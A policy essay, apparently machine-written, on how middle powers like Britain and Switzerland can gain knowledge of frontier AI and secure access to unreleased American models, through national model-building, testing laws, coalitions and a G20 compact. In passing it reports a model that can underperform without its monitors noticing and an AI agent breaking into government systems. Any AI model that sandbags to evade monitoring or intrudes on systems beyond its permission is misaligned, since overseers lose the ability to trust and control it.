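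The Swiss programme comes closest to giving the public sector first-hand knowledge. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The European Open Source AI Index praises the model's openness and criticises Mistral for releasing weights without data. But if anyone can study how the Swiss built Apertus, other governments can learn much of what the Swiss learned without paying for a model of their own. They would mainly miss the practical skill that people gain by making the mistakes themselves.

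### How far behind are the models?

One way to measure the distance is an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Anyone who uses the index has to check the version. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), but 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*. The score fell because version 5 of the index, which replaced version 4.3 around the end of October, contains different tests.

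On the older version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September and a preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 in October, a gap of 20 points. On version 5 the gap is 32. The finished Mistral model scored 26 on 2 December and the preview 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. A Google DeepMind table lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon at 59. Google is a competitor, but its figure for Astra matches Artificial Analysis' figure. Artificial Analysis reported in November that Gemini 4 Neon had made a small gain over Carbon, so the frontier has since moved slightly.

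The points cannot be converted directly into months. Still, Mistral Large 4 scored far below Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July and has already replaced, so Mistral is more than three months behind on this index. A better estimate would need version 5 scores for many older models, and those are scarce. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, found version 5 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have pages on the site.

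Raschka also breaks down Mistral's result by subject, on a scale from 0 to 100. Large 4 got 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. For a ministry that wants staff who understand dangerous capabilities, the low scores in coding and science matter more than the total, although the index doesn't directly measure skill at hacking or building weapons. Its tests are also mainly in English, so they are a poor measure of what India or Switzerland set out to achieve.

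Mistral has nevertheless improved quickly. Its Medium 3.5 model scores only 5 on the same version. A French official would have been wrong to dismiss the company because of its older models.

Computing power is harder to compare because the leading American companies don't publish what they use. Mistral says it trained Large 3, its previous flagship, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Colossus 2, the largest data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 processors. That is over 180 times as many, but the ratio exaggerates the difference in training because companies also use such sites to serve customers and run experiments.

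For Apertus, an outsider can estimate the computing power from published figures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a sixteenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. It is also close to Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which is much more capable, so computing power explains only part of the gap in capability. Kimi's developers had later methods, a different design and experience of training several large models. The comparison supports the first step of the argument for building, since some of what makes a good model is skill that a state can't get by buying processors.

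A national programme can build better models over time without buying more machines, but it may still fall further behind frontier developers. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a programme with the same machines could match a model that would take eight times as much computing power today (2^(24/8) = 8). But if frontier developers kept increasing their computing power fivefold each year, they would have 25 times as much by then, and they would have the better methods too. A determined state can build something like last year's model, but it has to keep increasing its spending to stay within a year of the frontier.

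### What a weaker model can teach

A team that trains a modest model learns things that help it understand a system card. It learns what data goes into a model, how easily test questions get into that data, and what training costs. For frontier models, processors account for roughly half to two-thirds of development costs and research staff for a quarter to half, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Someone who has managed a model's budget can more easily judge whether a company's account of its costs is plausible.

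Failed training runs may be even more instructive. Processors break down, the model stops improving for no obvious reason, or a change that worked on a small model does nothing on a larger one. An official who has dealt with these problems will know what to ask when a developer claims that a model is ready for release.

Testers benefit too. With a model of their own, they can hide a flaw in it on purpose and see whether their colleagues find it. OpenAI's admission that Astra can underperform without its monitors noticing makes this kind of practice valuable. But a team doesn't have to train a model from the beginning to do it. It can download one and retrain it. Willison (2026) points out that Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small Chinese open-weight model, scored 52 in August on the version of the index then in use. That was one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters to Qwen's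 27 billion. (None of these scores can be set beside Mistral's 26 on version 5.)

A government that builds a weaker model learns least about abilities that appear only in stronger ones, and these can come as a surprise. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish about 3% of the time (0.9³²), while one with a 98% chance would finish about 52% of the time. Researchers who had worked only with the first model might reasonably conclude that AI can't carry out long attacks.

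Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the numbers are only an illustration. But testers have met a similar problem. A larger token budget hardly helped the weak agents in the 2025 joint test, though it did help Mythos Preview. A national laboratory can guard against this by measuring success at individual steps and estimating what a more reliable model could do, but it would still be guessing about a model it has never used.

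Access to some information about frontier AI does not depend on technical skill. Even the best engineers in Seoul or Zurich could not have worked out that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website, or when Anthropic plans its next release.

### The sceptical case

Woodward and Rogoyski, whose August 2026 draft paper has not been peer reviewed, think that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. Frontier training runs will cost more than $1 billion each by 2027 if the recent trend continues. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The EU plans four or five sites of about that size, but it will have to import the processors. They also stress that "money alone does not buy" the frontier laboratories' accumulated know-how.

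About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in a CNAS index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. It still relies on American chips and had to accept American conditions to get them.

The paper is mainly about cyber defence and continuity of access, so it doesn't directly address whether building models teaches people something, but its cost estimates help in judging whether building is a sensible way to buy that knowledge. It estimates that independent testing, plus training people to run and adapt AI systems, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. At $50 million a year, the $3 billion price of the cheapest 100,000-processor cluster would pay for sixty years of that work. The estimates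 are rough, and a tester without access to closed models would waste some of the money, but testing and training would still be far cheaper even if the estimates were off by a lot.

A government may still have good reasons to build its own models. A model that handles Swiss German or Tamil well can be useful enough to hospitals and schools to justify its cost, and the government gains knowledge as a by-product. A government that mainly wants knowledge has more direct ways to get it.

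### Computing power, people and research offices

A government that already owns a supercomputer can reserve part of it for testers. The French AI and Digital Council wants some of Europe's public computing power to go to frontier research, and a share of that could be used for evaluation. Testers could then run the largest open-weight models on secure public machines instead of renting from an American cloud company. These machines could also store a closed model's weights if the EU AI Office ever ordered a company to hand them over, but the machines alone would not give anyone access to a closed model.

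Hiring people from the laboratories brings in experience that a national programme would need years to build. AISI did this early, and its results are better evidence of their value than anything the five programmes have produced so far. The French council sees an opportunity for Europe because many developers at American companies are foreign nationals affected by the administration's restrictions. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, so more may be willing to work elsewhere. But governments pay far less than AI companies, and former employees usually can't reveal confidential plans. Their knowledge of current methods also goes out of date quickly, so an institute has to keep recruiting.

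Hosting a developer's research office is a slower way for a country to gain experienced people. The company pays researchers in London or Paris while they learn how frontier models work, and some later move to a university or a government institute. While they work for the company, though, they have a duty to be loyal to it and keep its information confidential.

An American order can also affect these offices. The June export controls covered Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June, when a second letter from the Commerce Department exempted them from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

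## What could make access harder to withdraw?

Britain regained its access to unreleased American models in October 2026 by lobbying, and another dispute could end that access again. Politicians and researchers have proposed firmer arrangements, which differ mainly in whether they would bind the developer, the US government or both.

### A British law on testing

One argument for a law is that a company can turn away a tester that relies on its voluntary cooperation. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to a model. The MPs praised AISI's work but noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI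 will get early access, or that a company will act when the two disagree about a risk.

A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator, separate from AISI, could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. This separation would let AISI remain a partner to developers. But companies would know that AISI's findings could lead to a ban, so they might become more guarded anyway.

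The government has not gone that far. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree on how far rules should go. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Those powers could keep a dangerous model away from British users, but they would not give AISI access to an unreleased one.

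The closest thing to a new legal power is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government proposed on 19 October. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refused. On this reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the clause is too weak. The clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies can choose whether to report near misses. In the Commons, the minister had no ready example of a case that the clause would cover.

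Later regulations will settle many of the details, so the powers could turn out wider than Miller expects. But even on Smith's reading, the powers seem to depend on a British operator already using the model, which would be too late for a test before release.

Smith also raises the main objection to stricter rules, that developers may delay a model in Britain or not offer it there at all. The evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. Regulation, mostly data protection law, was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

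Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the EU waited for one only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Delays became rarer, and GovAI found none among models on general release in the first five months of 2026. However, neither Britain nor the EU enforced a testing requirement in those years, so the figures can't show how companies would respond to one.

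A testing law might burden a developer less than data protection law has. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that companies can satisfy different countries' AI rules cheaply, because only the paperwork changes and the model stays the same. Testing wouldn't change the model either, unless it found a serious fault. The company would mainly lose time. If the law gave testers three weeks and the company handed the model over on the day of its American release, the British launch would be delayed by at most three weeks. Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, would find Britain harder to avoid than OpenAI or Anthropic would. A testing law would not secure access, however, if an American export order forbade the company to comply.

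### Being useful to developers and Washington

British ministers have relied more on AISI's skill than on law. If its testers find weaknesses that companies and American officials have missed, both have a reason to keep giving them models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Narayan, the AI minister, wants Britain to add expertise in verification, or checking that AI systems comply with rules and standards. The Commons committee also sees a commercial opportunity in this, and thinks exporting such services could increase British influence over how AI develops.

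The October reversal is weak evidence for this strategy. AISI was just as skilled in September, when the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back their models, and it took political lobbying to reverse that request. AISI's reputation probably gave Narayan a better argument, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much it mattered.

Other countries' experience suggests that skill at testing is not enough to secure access. Singapore's testers led much of the international network's work on AI agents, yet there is no public record that they got early access to a closed American model. Japan obtained Claude Mythos Preview after the US Treasury Secretary took up the matter, and it wanted the model for defence rather than testing.

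Good testing should do more to discourage companies from withdrawing access than to discourage the US government from blocking it, because the companies benefit most directly from AISI's help with their safeguards.

### Pooling by middle powers

Several middle powers acting together might get what none could get alone. They could share the work of testing, jointly buy AI services from companies that give their testers early access, or make the same demand at the same time. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, describes how Europe could influence the developers of open models through trade and "the gravitational pull of the world's largest regulatory market" (CEPS, 2026). A coalition could try the same with the developers of closed models.

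The supply of chips might give a government outside the United States another means of pressure. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies. Some of these companies are in allied countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

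Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks middle powers overestimate what they can achieve. He argues that regulating foreign technology companies worked when the subject attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. He expects middle powers' position to worsen, because AI will disrupt their economies while most of the gains go elsewhere. He thinks they should focus on how people use AI within their borders.

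He is probably right about threats. A government that stopped buying American models would hurt its own banks and hospitals first. Holding back chip-making machines would cost ASML sales and slow production of chips the allies themselves need.

A coalition can also break up when one member gets a better offer. As far as is publicly known, Britain, for example, negotiated for AISI alone in October. Its cyber bill would also limit some sharing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would exclude Japan, India, South Korea and Singapore.

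Leicht's critique applies less to joint testing, which doesn't require a threat. Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers cannot write treaties that restrain frontier developers, but think they can build the practical arrangements around such treaties. Working with one group of testers would be less work for a developer than handling twenty separate requests. But the members would have to agree on who may see what, and a single refusal could shut them all out.

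### An agreement with the United States

Because the US government can overrule the developers, an ally could ask it to promise continued access. The Five Eyes alliance is an obvious model, because its members have kept exchanging intelligence for decades despite political quarrels. The parallel is imperfect because intelligence agencies share what they have collected, while private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI.

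Such an agreement could still solve the September problem by limiting how long American testers have a model to themselves. For example, AISI might receive the model after fifteen days even if the American review was unfinished. The administration has little reason to accept such a limit, and a later president could abandon the agreement. But leaving it would be public, unlike an informal request to two companies, so allies could protest. Governments outside the Five Eyes might gain nothing from the agreement.

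Belfield's much more ambitious 2024 proposal is for the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs together, at facilities with extensive security. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to big technology companies or a single state. Allies would get advanced chips in return for taking part, and would presumably learn about frontier models through their own staff on the project.

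The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on larger and larger training runs, which only the richest companies and states could pay for alone. Belfield thought a run in 2030 could use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. He conceded that the case for the plan would be weaker if developers found ways to get the same results with less computing power.

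A bigger difficulty in 2026 is that the plan needs an American government willing to share its most valuable technology, and this administration has asked companies to keep models from one of its closest allies. Belfield answers that such institutions may take years or decades and can grow in small steps, as the rules for nuclear energy did. That may be true, but a ministry preparing for next year's models can't wait that long. Under the plan, Washington could also withhold chips, as well as models, from a partner it had fallen out with.

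### The G20 plan

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

1. people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in
2. developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
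3. independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
4. AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The guardrails would help governments without testers most, especially if companies had to report incidents to the countries affected. But they don't give any government the right to test a model before release, and a company could choose its own independent experts unless the standards prevent it.

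As a G20 member, the United States could block or weaken the compact. Donald Trump has rejected calls for a coordinated global approach to regulating the AI industry, according to NDTV Profit. Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House researchers who think serious coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Burnham's commitment is also fairly new. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgement that AI seemed a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July.

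The plan has supporters outside government. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation, and that the governor of the Bank of England has called for more international cooperation on testing new models. Common standards could also have an effect without American agreement, because if banks and insurers came to expect an independent test of every new model, a developer that refused one would lose business. The Commons committee wants to go further and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

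### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. In a November essay, Amodei also included independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

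Evaluators with access to staff and records could learn about internal models, security and incidents, which foreign governments find hardest to see. But nobody seems to have publicly promised that those governments will receive the findings. The nearest precedent is discouraging, since Anthropic refused in December to give British MPs the unredacted text of METR's report on its research. The EU has better prospects, because companies that signed the Code of Practice must include available reports from outside evaluators in their Model Reports. It is uncertain whether this requirement would cover findings on a model that exists only inside the company.

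The US government could interrupt this route too. Under American export rules, a British evaluator in San Francisco could lose access to a controlled model, as Anthropic's foreign employees did in June. An American evaluator could keep access but might not be allowed to send the technical details to London.

A law could make access to the evaluators' findings less dependent on the company's goodwill. Stuart Harvey, who heads the company Datactic, suggests in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that transparency should be a condition of operating in Britain. Parliament could require developers to send the evaluators' reports to AISI, though some companies might then hire less thorough evaluators.

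### Is the dependence tolerable?

Governments may not need a guarantee for everything, because developers want foreign customers and many warnings are useful to everyone. In October, for example, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, according to Smith. Fixing it protects people in Kenya as well as in California. CEPS offers an optimistic reading in which Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview could set a norm that defenders learn of dangerous capabilities before attackers do.

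Commercial interest explains why most new models reach foreign buyers quickly. It less reliably ensures that governments get access to the most dangerous models, which companies have begun to release only to selected organisations, or that they hear bad news about a company's own conduct. OpenAI signed its agreement with South Australia before it told the federal government about the Medicare break-in. A company that wants to win customers may have a reason to delay such a warning.

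### Who could still cut the flow

| Proposal | Developer | US government | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| British testing law | By staying out of the British market | By export order | Parliament, by repealing it |
| Better testing | By ending voluntary cooperation | By request or order | Britain, by cutting AISI's funding |
| Middle-power coalition | By refusing, at the risk of losing many customers | By request or order | Members that make separate deals |
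| Agreement with Washington | By refusing, unless American law obliges it to share | By leaving the agreement | None |
| Allied project | Only by leaving the project | By excluding a partner or withholding chips | Partners that stop paying |
| Manchester Compact | By ignoring it, unless national laws enforce it | By refusing to join | Other G20 members |
| Evaluators inside companies | By redacting reports or ending the arrangement | By restricting what evaluators may see or send abroad | The evaluators, if they agree to secrecy |
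| Reliance on commercial interest | Whenever secrecy pays better | By request or order | None |

A British law would work better alongside an agreement with Washington than on its own. The law would deal with a developer that refused to cooperate, and the agreement would deal with a US administration that told the developer to refuse. Britain can pass the law by itself, but it has not yet said publicly what would persuade the United States to sign the agreement.
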